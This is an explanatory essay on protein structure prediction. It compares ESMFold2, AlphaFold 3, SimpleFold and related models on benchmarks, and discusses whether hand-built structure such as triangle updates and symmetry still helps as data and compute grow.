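For single proteins, adding an alignment closed about a quarter of the gap to a perfect score. ESMC therefore has not captured everything a search for related sequences can find. Another predictor, Chai-1, scored 0.81 without an alignment.

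Alignments help least with antibodies. The body produces new antibodies quickly in response to an infection, so an antibody and its target have no long shared history in which matching mutations could build up. The claim that ESMFold2 beats AlphaFold 3 from sequence alone is based on its lead on antibodies without an alignment, but that lead is small. By Tamarind Bio's count, the FoldBench antibody test contains 172 contact surfaces, so a lead of three percentage points amounts to about five of them. For protein complexes in general, Biohub claims first place only when ESMFold2 also receives alignments.

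In *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3*, Tamarind Bio, a company that sells access to such models, compares its own tests of three newer open models with published results for AlphaFold 3. The second column covers a harder set of antibody complexes, chosen to keep recent structures out of the models' training data.

| Model | FoldBench antibodies | Harder antibody set |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 47.9% | 60.9% |
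| ESMFold2 | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| Protenix-v2 | 67.1% | 58.2% |
| OpenDDE v1 | 76.1% | 64.5% |

A version of OpenDDE specialised for antibodies reached 68.2 per cent on the harder set. ESMFold2 beat AlphaFold 3 on both sets but didn't lead on either.

ESMFold2's 71.1 per cent is also about 20 points above Biohub's own figure for what appears to be the same benchmark. One likely reason is a larger number of predictions per complex, since Biohub found that ESMFold2 improves steadily when it makes more predictions and selects the one with the highest confidence. Tamarind Bio gave the three newer models identical inputs and settings but did not rerun AlphaFold 3, which may have made fewer predictions. Tamarind Bio's *ESMFold2 and ESM-C* states that the company was a launch partner for ESMFold2, so its tests are only partly independent.

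In *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*, Callaway and Naddaf (2026) quote an outside computational biologist, Sergey Ovchinnikov, who co-authored the ESM-2 study with Zhang. He found the results on interacting proteins impressive but not very surprising, because other recent models had made similar progress and Biohub had not compared ESMFold2 directly with all of them.

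Speed is a clearer advantage. ESMFold2 takes 15.8 seconds for a protein of 1,024 residues, which is only about 1.3 times as fast as AlphaFold 3. But Biohub's *A world model of protein biology* claims a roughly tenfold speedup when ESMFold2 works from a single sequence. Much of that larger speedup probably comes from skipping the alignment.

This speed made the new ESM Atlas possible. It contains 6.8 billion sequences and 1.1 billion predicted structures. That is over 800 million more structures than the AlphaFold database has, and about 300 million more than the earlier ESM atlas, which had grown since its release. Most of the entries are poorly studied metagenomic proteins. Martin Steinegger, a computational biologist at Seoul National University, told Callaway and Naddaf that his biggest question was how well ESMFold2 handles proteins very different from known ones. His team had found that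 the first ESMFold was not especially good at unusual structures, particularly among metagenomic proteins.

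## What did AlphaFold 3 remove, and can the rest go too?

AlphaFold 3 dropped most of AlphaFold 2's alignment processing and all of its built-in rotational symmetry, but it kept the pair representation and the triangle updates. Apple's SimpleFold then dropped both. Its average TM-score was 3 per cent below AlphaFold 2's on one standard test and 15 per cent below on a harder one. But Apple trained SimpleFold mainly on the predictions of models that have triangle updates, so it doesn't show that anyone could have reached this accuracy without them.

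### From AlphaFold 2 to AlphaFold 3

Google DeepMind and its sister drug-discovery company, Isomorphic Labs, developed AlphaFold 3, which predicts the joint structure of proteins, DNA, RNA, small molecules and ions (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024, *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*). AlphaFold 2 was poorly suited to this because several of its parts were designed for chains of amino acids. For example, its structure module moved rigid triangles of protein backbone atoms into place, which drug molecules lack.

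AlphaFold 3 divides its input into tokens. Each standard amino acid or nucleotide (a unit of DNA or RNA) is one token. In any other molecule, each heavy (non-hydrogen) atom is a token. For example, ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, has 31 heavy atoms. When a protein of 300 residues is bound to ATP, the network receives 331 tokens, and its pair table has 331², or about 110,000, entries. Some of these entries link a residue to a single atom of ATP.

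| Part | AlphaFold 2 | AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 48 blocks revise it together with the pair table | 4 simpler blocks read it, then the network discards it |
| Main network | Evoformer, 48 blocks | Pairformer, 48 blocks |
| Pair representation and triangle updates | Yes | Yes, largely unchanged |
| Placing the atoms | A structure module moves rigid triangles and sets side-chain angles | A diffusion module places every atom directly |
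| Rotational symmetry | Built into the layers | Learned from rotated examples |
| Bond geometry | Penalties during training | Learned from examples |

In AlphaFold 3, everything the network takes from the alignment has to enter the pair table within four blocks. The Pairformer then works only on the pair table and one list of numbers for each token.

This reduced the computation spent on alignments but not the need for them. AlphaFold 3 loses accuracy on proteins with few known relatives, much as AlphaFold-Multimer 2.3 (the version of AlphaFold 2 for protein complexes) does. The pair table that the Pairformer revises already contains evidence from the alignment. *Evaluating Deep Learning Based Structure Prediction Methods on Antibody-Antigen Complexes* describes the Pairformer as a module "which does not rely on co-evolution", but this is true only of its layers.

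DeepMind replaced the structure module partly because Abramson and colleagues had seen in experiments on AlphaFold 2 that removing most of the module's complexity lowered accuracy only modestly. This agrees with the small effect of removing invariant point attention. The module's rigid triangles and side-chain angles would also have been awkward to extend to arbitrary molecules.

The triangle updates, by contrast, apply to any molecule. The triangle inequality holds for any three points in space, so an operation that relates three residues works equally well for two residues and an atom of a drug. Most of what AlphaFold 3 dropped was specific to proteins. The exception is built-in rotational symmetry, which is just as general as the triangle inequality, but which DeepMind found a way to teach the model with little compute.

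### How the diffusion module places atoms

To train the diffusion module, the program takes a known structure, moves every atom by a random amount and has the network predict the original positions. The noise level σ sets the typical size of these movements. When σ is small, the network mostly has to correct bonds and angles between neighbouring atoms. When σ is large, it has to predict the overall arrangement of the atoms.

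To make a prediction, the program starts with randomly placed atoms and a large σ, and then reduces the noise in steps. In simplified form, each step computes

x_new = x̂ + (σ_new / σ) × (x − x̂)

where x is an atom's current position and x̂ is the network's estimate of its final position. If the step halves the noise level, the atom moves halfway towards the estimate. The network then makes a new estimate from the improved structure. The invented example below follows one coordinate of one atom, in ångströms.

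| Step | Noise level | Current position | Network's estimate | Next noise level | New position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 4 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 1 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 3.75 | 2.8 | 0 | 2.8 |

The first estimate was slightly off, but its direction only had to be roughly right. All the atoms move together, and the pair table guides every estimate.

The method is close to one other researchers developed for generating images. It also let AlphaFold 3 do without AlphaFold 2's penalties for impossible bonds. Suppose a loop of the chain could lie in either of two places. A network trained to give one answer with the smallest error may put the loop in between, with distorted bonds. A diffusion model picks one place and puts the loop there with normal bonds, even if the place is wrong.

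Diffusion made it harder to estimate confidence. AlphaFold 2 produced a complete structure at every training step and learned to predict that structure's errors. Diffusion training covers a single noise level at a time, so it produces no finished structure to check. DeepMind had AlphaFold 3 generate a full structure during training, using fewer and larger steps than usual, and trained the confidence estimates on that structure's errors.

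### Teaching symmetry by rotating the examples

AlphaFold 2's invariant point attention guaranteed that rotating a protein would not change its predicted shape. AlphaFold 3's diffusion module works on raw coordinates and has no such guarantee. Instead, the program randomly rotates and shifts each structure during training. If an atom is at (3, 0, 0), a quarter turn about the vertical axis moves it to (0, 3, 0), and the network has to recover that position from noisy coordinates. After enough examples, the network handles all orientations about equally well.

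AlphaGo Zero used the same approach when it trained on all eight rotations and reflections of a Go position. A molecule can have infinitely many orientations, so AlphaFold 3 trains on only a sample of them. DeepMind made this sample large with little extra computation. Each early training step used 256 inputs and 48 noisy versions of each, 12,288 in total, but the main network, which takes a lot of computation, had to process each input only once.

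People still supply the fact that orientation doesn't matter, but they now put it in the training data instead of the network's layers. They also have to know which changes keep a structure correct. A mirror image, for instance, would be a wrong training example because it has the wrong handedness.

Random rotation works well because the program can calculate the right answer for a rotated molecule exactly. Rotation resembles self-play in this one respect, but there is no similar way to create a new protein structure from an old one.

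### What one model for many molecules achieved

Abramson and colleagues compared AlphaFold 3 with specialised programs for each kind of molecule.

| Task | Test set | Compared with | AlphaFold 3's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins with small molecules | PoseBusters, 428 structures | Vina, a standard docking program | Much higher |
| Proteins with DNA or RNA | Recent structures under 1,000 residues | RoseTTAFold2NA | Higher |
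| RNA alone | 10 targets from CASP's 2022 round | The best AI entry | Higher |
| RNA alone | The same 10 targets | The best entry with expert help | Lower |
| Antibodies with their targets | 71 recent complexes | AlphaFold-Multimer 2.3 | Higher |
| Single proteins | Recent structures | AlphaFold-Multimer 2.3 | Higher |

PoseBusters counts a prediction as correct if the small molecule lies within an average of 2 ångströms of its true position in the protein's binding pocket. Docking programs such as Vina normally start from the protein's experimentally solved structure, which would not be available for a new target. AlphaFold 3 used only the protein's sequence and the small molecule's chemical formula, but did far better. A gap this large would arise by chance about twice in 10 trillion trials. For this test, DeepMind trained a separate model on structures released before October 2019, so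 its training data included none of the test complexes.

The PoseBusters result is weaker evidence that AlphaFold 3 can handle unfamiliar proteins, because DeepMind did not remove test proteins similar to those in the training data, although it did for its tests of protein chains. For small molecules chemically bonded to a protein, removing the similar cases would have left only five groups to test.

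AlphaFold 3 also had too little data for some parts of its training. It learned local structure quickly, reaching 97 per cent of its best score within 20,000 training steps, while contacts between proteins took 60,000. Some abilities peaked early and then got worse, most likely because the network was memorising the few examples it had. The developers changed how often each kind of example appeared and stopped training at the best compromise between abilities. More computation would not have solved the problem, because what was lacking was experimental structures. Even so, Abramson and colleagues conclude that the right deep learning design can "massively reduce the amount of data required".

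### Errors that came with diffusion

AlphaFold 3 sometimes gets the handedness of a molecule wrong. One enzyme in the PoseBusters set binds a sugar acid called beta-D-glucuronic acid, but AlphaFold 3 predicted the alpha form, which differs in the arrangement around a single carbon atom. This happened even though the model's input includes a reference structure of each small molecule with the correct handedness.

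To correct this, DeepMind generated 25 candidates for each complex and divided a candidate's score by 100 if the small molecule had the wrong handedness or overlapped the protein. A faulty candidate should then be selected only if all or nearly all the others are faulty too. Wrong handedness still appeared in 4.4 per cent of the final predictions, so the network must have made errors repeatedly in those cases.

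Atoms can also overlap. In complexes made of several copies of one protein, Abramson and colleagues saw entire chains overlap. Penalising overlaps when ranking candidates removed most of these cases. Nearly all the rest involved proteins bound to DNA or RNA, with more than 100 nucleotides and more than 2,000 residues in total.

A third problem is invented structure. Many proteins have stretches with no fixed shape. AlphaFold 2 drew these as long, loose ribbons, which users learned to recognise. A diffusion model tends to produce something that looks like a real protein, so AlphaFold 3 at first filled these stretches with compact, plausible shapes. DeepMind greatly reduced this by adding AlphaFold-Multimer's predictions to the training data, so that AlphaFold 3 would imitate the ribbons, and by favouring candidates with more exposed surface. The remaining inventions usually get low confidence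 scores.

These remedies reintroduced some of the knowledge DeepMind had taken out of the network. Rules about handedness and overlapping atoms now help choose among finished structures, and the model learns from its training data to predict disordered regions as the old design did.

Other limitations predate AlphaFold 3's use of diffusion. AlphaFold 3 predicts the fixed shapes found in the Protein Data Bank, and running it many times does not reproduce the range of shapes that a protein takes in solution. For instance, the protein cereblon is open on its own and closes when certain drugs bind to it, but AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed shape both with and without a drug.

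### SimpleFold removes the triangles

In *SimpleFold*, Wang, Lu and colleagues at Apple (2025) removed the alignment, the pair representation and the triangle updates. They regard these parts as an attempt to hard-code current understanding of how protein structures arise, and wanted the network to learn this from data instead. They compare the task to generating an image from a text description, with the amino-acid sequence as the text. Their model handles only single proteins.

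SimpleFold uses flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. In training, the program mixes a true structure x with random noise ε:

x_t = t × x + (1 − t) × ε

The mixture x_t is pure noise at t = 0 and the true structure at t = 1. The network receives x_t and has to predict the velocity x − ε, which leads from the noise to the structure. Suppose an atom's true coordinate is 6 and its noise is −2. At t = 0.25, the mixture is 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × (−2) = 0, and the correct velocity is 6 − (−2) = 8. Moving at that velocity for the remaining 0.75 of the time takes the atom to 0 + 0.75 × 8 = 6.

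The network has four stages:

1. A small transformer processes the noisy atoms. Each atom can exchange information only with atoms of residues close to it in the sequence.
2. The program averages the atoms of each residue into one token and attaches the residue's ESM-2 embedding.
3. A large transformer processes all the residues together. It keeps one list of numbers for each residue and no table of pairs.
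4. Another small transformer turns the result into a velocity for every atom.

As in AlphaFold 3, the training program randomly rotates the structures because none of the layers handles orientation. A second training target, based on the lDDT score, rewards correct distances between nearby atoms.

The largest version has 3 billion parameters and was trained on about 9 million structures. Wang and colleagues tested it on 183 proteins from CAMEO and 70 from CASP14. The table gives average TM-scores. AlphaFlow and ESMFlow are versions of AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold that other researchers retrained with flow matching.

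| Model | Evolutionary evidence | Triangle updates | CAMEO | CASP14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Alignment | Yes | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| AlphaFlow | Alignment | Yes | 0.840 | 0.740 |
| ESMFold | ESM-2 | Yes | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| ESMFlow | ESM-2 | Yes | 0.818 | 0.627 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion | ESM-2 | No | 0.837 | 0.720 |
| SimpleFold, 100 million | ESM-2 | No | 0.803 | 0.611 |

The comparison between SimpleFold and ESMFold is the most informative about the triangle updates, because both models get their evolutionary evidence from ESM-2. They perform about equally well, with ESMFold slightly better on the CAMEO proteins and SimpleFold slightly better on the harder CASP14 set, although both have a median score of 0.792 there. ESMFold has triangle updates and still scores well below AlphaFold 2 on CASP14, so SimpleFold's similar shortfall probably comes mostly from the lack of an alignment.

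The training method also affects the scores. AlphaFlow and ESMFlow both did worse than the models they were adapted from. Wang and colleagues explain that these tests usually count only one structure as correct, which favours a model trained to give a single best answer. SimpleFold clearly beat ESMFlow and came close to AlphaFlow on CASP14, even though AlphaFlow uses alignments. But SimpleFold, unlike those two, was designed for flow matching from the start.

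Flow matching helps when a protein has more than one shape. In one test, Wang and colleagues compared the spread of predicted shapes with molecular dynamics simulations, which model the motion of every atom. The correlation between predicted and simulated flexibility was 0.44 for SimpleFold and 0.10 for AlphaFold 2. Feeding AlphaFold 2 random parts of the alignment, a common way to make its predictions vary, raised its correlation to 0.22. After extra training on simulations, AlphaFlow reached 0.48 and SimpleFold 0.45.

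Larger versions of SimpleFold were generally more accurate, especially on CASP14. The TM-score there rose from 0.674 at 360 million parameters to 0.720 at 3 billion, or about 0.015 per doubling. At that rate, SimpleFold would need almost a trillion parameters to match AlphaFold 2. This estimate is very rough, and the rate may overstate the benefit of size, because the largest version also had about four times as many training structures as the others. Adding an alignment would probably close the gap more efficiently.

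### What SimpleFold learned from its predecessors

SimpleFold's claim to use only general-purpose transformer blocks is accurate, but much knowledge about proteins reaches those blocks in other ways. Some of it comes from human design choices, such as grouping atoms by residue and restricting the first stage to nearby residues. The position encoding for each atom comes from a standard three-dimensional model of its amino acid, which a rule-based chemistry program generates.

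More of it comes from ESM-2, which already stores much of what an alignment would provide. The largest share probably comes from the training structures. Only about 160,000 of the 9 million are experimental. Some 270,000 are AlphaFold 2 predictions for well-studied proteins, and the other 8.6 million come from a collection that combines the AlphaFold database with Meta's ESM Metagenomic Atlas. SimpleFold therefore trained on about 55 predicted structures for every experimental one, and all the predictions came from AlphaFold 2 or ESMFold, which have the parts SimpleFold leaves out.

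SimpleFold learned partly from earlier models' predictions, as DeepMind's chess transformer learned from Stockfish, and it is unclear how well either would have done without them. Wang and colleagues came close to testing this for SimpleFold by training a 700-million-parameter version on four datasets, starting with experimental structures alone and adding predicted ones in stages. Accuracy tended to rise with each addition, so SimpleFold benefited from the predictions, as most networks would. Testing whether triangle updates reduce the amount of data needed would require training a second network, with triangle updates, on the same four datasets. If that network were much more accurate than SimpleFold when both were trained on experimental structures alone, but no more accurate when both were trained on the full set, then triangle updates would be a substitute for data that predicted structures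 now provide.

General-purpose language models go much further in removing protein-specific parts. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that GPT-6 models could design new proteins using only written reasoning and code, and that the latest ones matched or beat specialised models on most tasks. The clear exception was predicting a complete structure from a sequence. IT之家's *OpenAI 称 GPT-6 无需“外援”即可设计蛋白质，实验室初步验证有效*, a Chinese news article, gives an average TM-score of 0.38 for OpenAI's internal model and 0.93 for ESMFold2. A score of 0.38 is too low for two structures to count as having the same fold.

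### Why other developers keep the triangle updates

More than a year after SimpleFold appeared, most leading structure predictors still use a pair representation and some kind of triangle update. Wang and colleagues point out that the open models Boltz-1, Chai-1 and Protenix reproduce AlphaFold 3's architecture and have both. OpenFold3, an open version of AlphaFold 3 that others can train and adapt, also has both. ESMFold2 is a partial exception, since it uses triangle multiplication but no triangle attention.

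Developers keep these parts even though the computation they require grows with the cube of the number of tokens. *TurboPairFormer* (Ran, Lowman and colleagues, 2026) describes how triangle attention works through the pair table one row at a time, running ordinary attention among all the pairs that involve a particular token.

Standard attention software does not handle this calculation well. Every row uses the same table of biases, so during training the program must add up corrections to it from all the rows. Some existing programs calculate the same numbers three times, one stores a very large intermediate table, and another adds the corrections in an unpredictable order, so repeated runs give slightly different results.

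TurboPairFormer, released in October 2026, calculates each set of numbers once and adds the corrections in a fixed order. Ran and colleagues tested it by training OpenFold3 on 16 Nvidia H100 graphics processors. With 768 tokens, an average training step took 12.6 seconds with TurboPairFormer, about 14 with Nvidia's code and about 22 with OpenFold3's own. When they continued training from the same saved model, OpenFold3's code produced invalid numbers within 10 steps, while an early build of TurboPairFormer ran for 400 steps without producing any.

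This work supports both sides of the argument over built-in structure. Triangle attention fits Sutton's warning about added complexity, since specialists have to write and debug custom code for it, while SimpleFold can use the same fast attention software as language models. But Nvidia, ByteDance (which develops Protenix) and several academic groups have decided the extra work is worthwhile. Habit may be part of the reason, because a team that copies AlphaFold 3 closely knows the design works.

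In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs announced IsoDDE, its drug design engine and the most advanced commercial system. The company claimed that IsoDDE more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a difficult test with small molecules. Its technical report gives results but does not describe the architecture, so IsoDDE is not evidence for or against triangle updates.

### Do these models work on unfamiliar complexes?

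Antibodies are a hard test for AlphaFold 3 and its copies because alignments give little help with them. *What does AlphaFold3 learn about antibody and nanobody docking* reports that a single run of AlphaFold 3 failed to correctly place 65 per cent of antibodies and nanobodies (small single-chain relatives of antibodies). Of its open copies, Boltz-1 produced a highly accurate result for 4 per cent of antibodies and 5 per cent of nanobodies, and Chai-1 for none of the antibodies and 3 per cent of the nanobodies.

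The same tests also measured error on the antibody's most variable loop, which often makes contact with the target. For unbound antibodies, the median error on this loop was 2.1 ångströms for Boltz-1 and 2.9 for AlphaFold 3. Boltz-1 could therefore predict the loop's shape fairly well and still not find where it attaches to the target. This suggests that the main difficulty is predicting how two molecules fit together.

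Abramson and colleagues found that AlphaFold 3's antibody predictions were still improving after 1,000 runs, each starting from different random numbers and producing five candidates. Predictions for other kinds of complex generally did not improve in this way. Running a model many times is a generic way to use more computation to improve accuracy, similar to searching longer in chess. It works only if the model sometimes produces the right answer and its confidence score ranks that answer above the others.

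ESMFold2 and the other newer open models that Tamarind Bio tested did better on FoldBench's antibodies. The company had been sceptical of the developers' claims because many earlier models had done worse in independent tests than their developers reported.

CASP's blind test is a stricter check. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that predictors missed no folds among single proteins in the 2024 round. Complexes were much harder. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that more than 30 per cent of the targets were highly challenging, especially those with antibodies, and that each group correctly predicted only about a quarter of these. Most groups had built their methods on AlphaFold-Multimer or AlphaFold 3, so the results reflect the limits of that family of designs. Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025), in *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for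 users in need of biomolecular structure prediction*, note that specialised docking methods showed promise on antibodies, where AlphaFold's approach was weakest.

The 2024 round also tested small molecules, and deep learning predictions often fell short of experimental accuracy, especially where few similar complexes were known (CASP, 2026). AlphaFold 3's strong result on PoseBusters, which did not exclude proteins similar to the model's training data, is therefore probably a poor guide to its accuracy on truly new targets.

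CASP's organisers thought the 2024 results suggested a plateau, and designed the 2026 round, CASP17, around areas where deep learning had yet to succeed, including immune complexes, proteins with few known relatives, and molecules that change shape. The assessors were due to release their results just before a conference in Rome that began on 30 November.

In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, an early account for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, 毛 and 杨 (2026) report that a group from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin took first place in several categories, including single proteins, immune complexes and protein complexes overall. The group's system, EnsembleFold, collects additional evolutionary information, runs several prediction programs side by side and selects the best of their structures. The article is based on information from the supercomputing centre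 and gives rankings without scores, so we can't tell how large the lead was or whether predictions of immune complexes have become reliable. If the account is accurate, the winners put more effort into collecting related sequences, the evidence that SimpleFold tried to do without, and used an exascale supercomputer.

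## When does hand-built structure lose to scale, and when does it win?

Hand-built structure tends to lose to scale when it encodes a human opinion and training data is plentiful, but it tends to keep its value when it encodes an exact fact or when data is scarce. Chess and Go programs can generate plentiful data through self-play, and they have since lost most of their hand-written opinions. Protein structures are expensive to determine, which helps explain why the leading predictors still use alignments and triangle updates. Sutton's essay does not draw these distinctions. It advises against hand-coding symmetries, which can be exactly true, as well as looser beliefs about objects and agents.

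### What an assumption saves and what it costs

A built-in assumption narrows the range of solutions that a program can learn. If the assumption is right, the program needs fewer examples to find the best solution, but a wrong assumption excludes that solution however much data the program has.

Suppose two programs learn to score chess positions by adding up weighted features. The restricted program has 10 weights, because its designer assumed that a bishop is worth the same in every position. The unrestricted program has 100, so it can value a bishop more on an open board than behind its own pawns. For simple weighted sums like these, the average squared error that comes from having too few examples is roughly

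error = number of weights × noise / n

where n is the number of examples and the noise measures how much the training scores vary by chance. Let the noise be 1. If the assumption about bishops is wrong, the restricted program also has a fixed error, here 0.05, that never shrinks.

| Examples | Restricted, assumption right | Restricted, assumption wrong | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.500 |
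| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.060 | 0.100 |
| 1,800 | 0.006 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.051 | 0.010 |
| 100,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0501 | 0.001 |

With the wrong assumption, the restricted program leads until 1,800 examples and then falls behind for good. Sutton describes this pattern of an early gain followed by a plateau. If the assumption were nearly right, with a fixed error of 0.005, the restricted program would lead until 18,000 examples. Nielsen complains that Sutton's word "ultimately" gives no time scale. In this example, the time scale depends on how wrong the assumption is and how fast new examples arrive.

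When the assumption is right, the restricted program has a tenth of the other's error at every number of training examples. But by 100,000 examples both errors are tiny, so a designer might drop a correct assumption to simplify the program.

The ceiling can sometimes be calculated exactly. *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (2023) uses handwritten digits as an example. If a network is built to give the same answer when an image is turned upside down, that assumption is right for 0 but wrong for 6, which becomes a 9. For 4 it is neither, because upside-down 4s don't occur in the data. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) reports that an assumption of this last kind may even help. Because the network has to give a 6 and the matching 9 the same label, it can do no better than choose the more common one.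 If 12 per cent of the digits are 6s and 8 per cent are 9s, at least 8 per cent of its answers will be wrong, however long it trains.

The amount of data a correct symmetry saves is less certain. Theory predicts that a network built to treat n versions of each input as equivalent needs only 1/n as many examples. *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate* (Adly, 2026) tested this with small networks that had to learn a pattern repeating n times around a ring. The estimated saving roughly matched the theory, but the more cautious of two error ranges included no saving. More clearly, a network with the wrong symmetry, which rotated its inputs by 0.7 times the correct angle, did worse than a network with no symmetry built in. Adly, an independent researcher, describes the work as exploratory.

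### How fast new data arrives

Self-play supplies new games for as long as someone pays for the computers. Experimental structures arrive far more slowly.

The Protein Data Bank held 247,287 structures at the end of 2025, according to RCSB PDB's *Data Deposition/Biocuration Services and Archive Management*. AlphaZero played that many games of chess in about three minutes of training. A game and a structure carry different amounts of information, but the difference in the supply of examples is so large that this hardly matters.

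The Protein Data Bank released 17,589 new structures in 2025 and grew by 7.7 per cent. In 2000 it released only 2,624 but grew by 24 per cent, according to the yearly counts in RCSB PDB's *PDB Statistics*. At 17,589 structures a year, the archive would take another 14 years to double. In the invented example above, a program with 1,800 examples would need ten times as many to expose an assumption that was only slightly wrong. A game program could generate them almost at once, but the Protein Data Bank would take about 30 years to grow tenfold, even if it kept growing by 7.7 per cent a year.

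Laboratories are determining molecular structures faster. Researchers submitted 20,974 structures to the Protein Data Bank (PDB) in 2025, the first year with more than 20,000. X-ray crystallography produced 53 per cent of them and electron microscopy 45 per cent. wwPDB's *20,000 Structures Deposited to the PDB in 2025* (2025) attributes the growth to better microscopy, faster crystallography and modelling tools that include AI. Structure predictors may therefore be helping to produce the experimental data that later predictors will learn from. But each structure still needs a purified sample and time on a machine.

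This difference in data supply makes correct hand-built structure more valuable for proteins than for games. OpenFold came close to its full accuracy with under 8 per cent of the protein structures usually used for training, and needing less data matters more when collecting it would take decades.

### Stretching scarce data by distillation

Distillation partly makes up for the shortage of experimental protein structures. A teacher model can predict structures for millions of known sequences, so a student model can train on far more kinds of protein than the experimental archive contains.

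The student also learns the teacher's mistakes. Suppose a teacher predicts 100,000 structures, 90,000 good and 10,000 bad, and a filter based on the teacher's own confidence keeps 80 per cent of the good ones and 10 per cent of the bad ones. That leaves 72,000 good structures and 1,000 bad ones, so only about 1.4 per cent of the training set is wrong. If those errors were random, they would mostly cancel out, which is one reason a student can outperform its teacher, as AlphaFold 2's did.

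But the errors that pass such a filter are systematic, because they are wrong predictions that the teacher made with high confidence. AlphaFold 2 gave a shortened form of myoglobin nearly the same shape as the complete protein, although the shortened chain probably cannot fold. A student trained on many such predictions would learn to make the same error, and training on more of them would only make it do so more consistently. A systematic error in the teacher therefore limits how accurate the student can become, just as a wrong assumption does, even if the student's own network has no restrictions.

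Sutton thinks synthetic training data is "a big mistake". In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he argues that such data will be wrong because the program that generates it is tiny compared with the world it is supposed to represent. Javed, his former student and now business partner, adds that people still have to decide which synthetic data is good, so human expertise remains the bottleneck.

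That objection was about language models and robots, and it only partly applies here. AlphaZero's simulated games are real games of chess, so the simulation is exact. AlphaFold 2's predicted structures can differ from the real ones, yet training on them (self-distillation) still made it more accurate. The errors matter most for proteins unlike any that experiments have covered, where nobody can easily check the predictions.

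### Exact facts and human opinions

Some assumptions are exactly true, such as the rules of chess and the fact that rotating a molecule does not change its shape. The value assigned to a bishop is an opinion that may be good, but it depends on the position, and strong players disagree about it. Many assumptions fall in between. The table shows what happened to some of the assumptions in the systems covered so far.

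| Assumption | Status | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| The rules of chess and Go | Exact | AlphaZero kept them. MuZero learned a substitute for looking ahead but still trained on games that followed them. |
| A rotated or reflected Go position is equivalent | Exact | AlphaZero dropped it and played more games. |
| A molecule's shape does not depend on its orientation | Exact | AlphaFold 3 moved it from the layers to the training data. |
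| Distances among three points are related | Exact | AlphaFold 3 kept the triangle updates. SimpleFold dropped them. |
| Touching residues tend to change together | Usually true | AlphaFold 3 still uses alignments. ESMFold2 can work without them, less accurately. |
| Having the move is an advantage in chess | Usually true | Stockfish still uses it to shorten its search. |
| Hand-set values for pieces and patterns | Opinion | Stockfish deleted them in 2023. |
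| Human players' moves are the ones to imitate | Opinion | AlphaGo Zero dropped it. |

Developers have mostly deleted the hand-built opinions and have not brought them back. There was direct evidence that some were wrong. For example, Deep Blue's team had set the weights for pawn shelter systematically too low. Developers dropped exact facts because the facts were easy to learn from examples or because the layers that enforced them were awkward to extend.

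Stockfish's threat inputs give the network exact facts about which piece attacks which, but people chose to include those facts. The engine's rule about having the move shows that an inexact assumption can also last, if people keep checking that it helps.

Danilo Rezende of DeepMind made a similar distinction in a comment that Nielsen quotes. He thought the bitter lesson applies more where domain knowledge is "weak or hard to express mathematically", and he named protein folding among the fields that had advanced by combining knowledge such as symmetries with machine learning. AlphaFold 3 later weakened his example by dropping the built-in symmetry, though it kept other domain knowledge.

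### Does a correct symmetry still help at scale?

If a correct assumption only reduces the amount of data a network needs, its value should fade as data becomes plentiful. Several groups have tested this by comparing networks that have rotational symmetry built in with networks that have to learn it.

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, trained two transformers to predict how solid objects move and collide, one with rotation, shift and reflection symmetries built in and one of standard design. With limited data, the standard network did much worse, but adding rotated copies of the examples closed the gap, provided it trained on them enough times. With unlimited data and equal computation, the network with built-in symmetries still had about half the standard network's error throughout the range from 10^16 to 10^19 operations. By their fitted formula,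 the standard network would need about 13 times as much computation to halve its error.

That advantage may be smaller in practice, because networks with the same operation count differed by up to a factor of ten in training time, and the symmetric network used the hardware less efficiently. The fitted curves converge very slowly. Extrapolated, they would cross near 10^27 operations, a hundred million times the largest budget tested, but the uncertainty is large enough that they might never cross.

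Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the advantage grows. Their networks predicted the energy of molecules and the forces on their atoms, and the error fell with computation C as

error ∝ C^(−γ)

where a larger γ means faster improvement. It was 0.14 for a network without built-in symmetry and 0.40 for the one with the most elaborate symmetry. A tenfold increase in computation therefore cut the first network's error by about 28 per cent and the second's by about 60 per cent. Training on rotated copies did not change the first network's γ. This is the opposite of Sutton's stronger claim, that built-in knowledge eventually holds a system back.

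But the four designs they compared differed in more than symmetry, and every model had to fit on a single graphics processor. They also left out plain transformers, which had been unstable in their tests. Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained plain transformers on a closely related task in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*. Their billion-parameter network was competitive on some measures with a specialised one trained with the same data and amount of computation. It also learned to attend less to distant atoms, with attention falling off at around 6 to 12 ångströms, roughly the cutoff that designers of specialised networks choose by hand.

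Building a correct symmetry into a network can also impose an incorrect restriction. *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* (2026) explains that symmetric networks need steeply more computation to represent finer angular detail. Designers therefore limit this detail, which may leave the network unable to represent the right answer. The paper's unrestricted network matched or beat published reference models while taking less computation to run, and larger versions came closer to obeying the symmetry.

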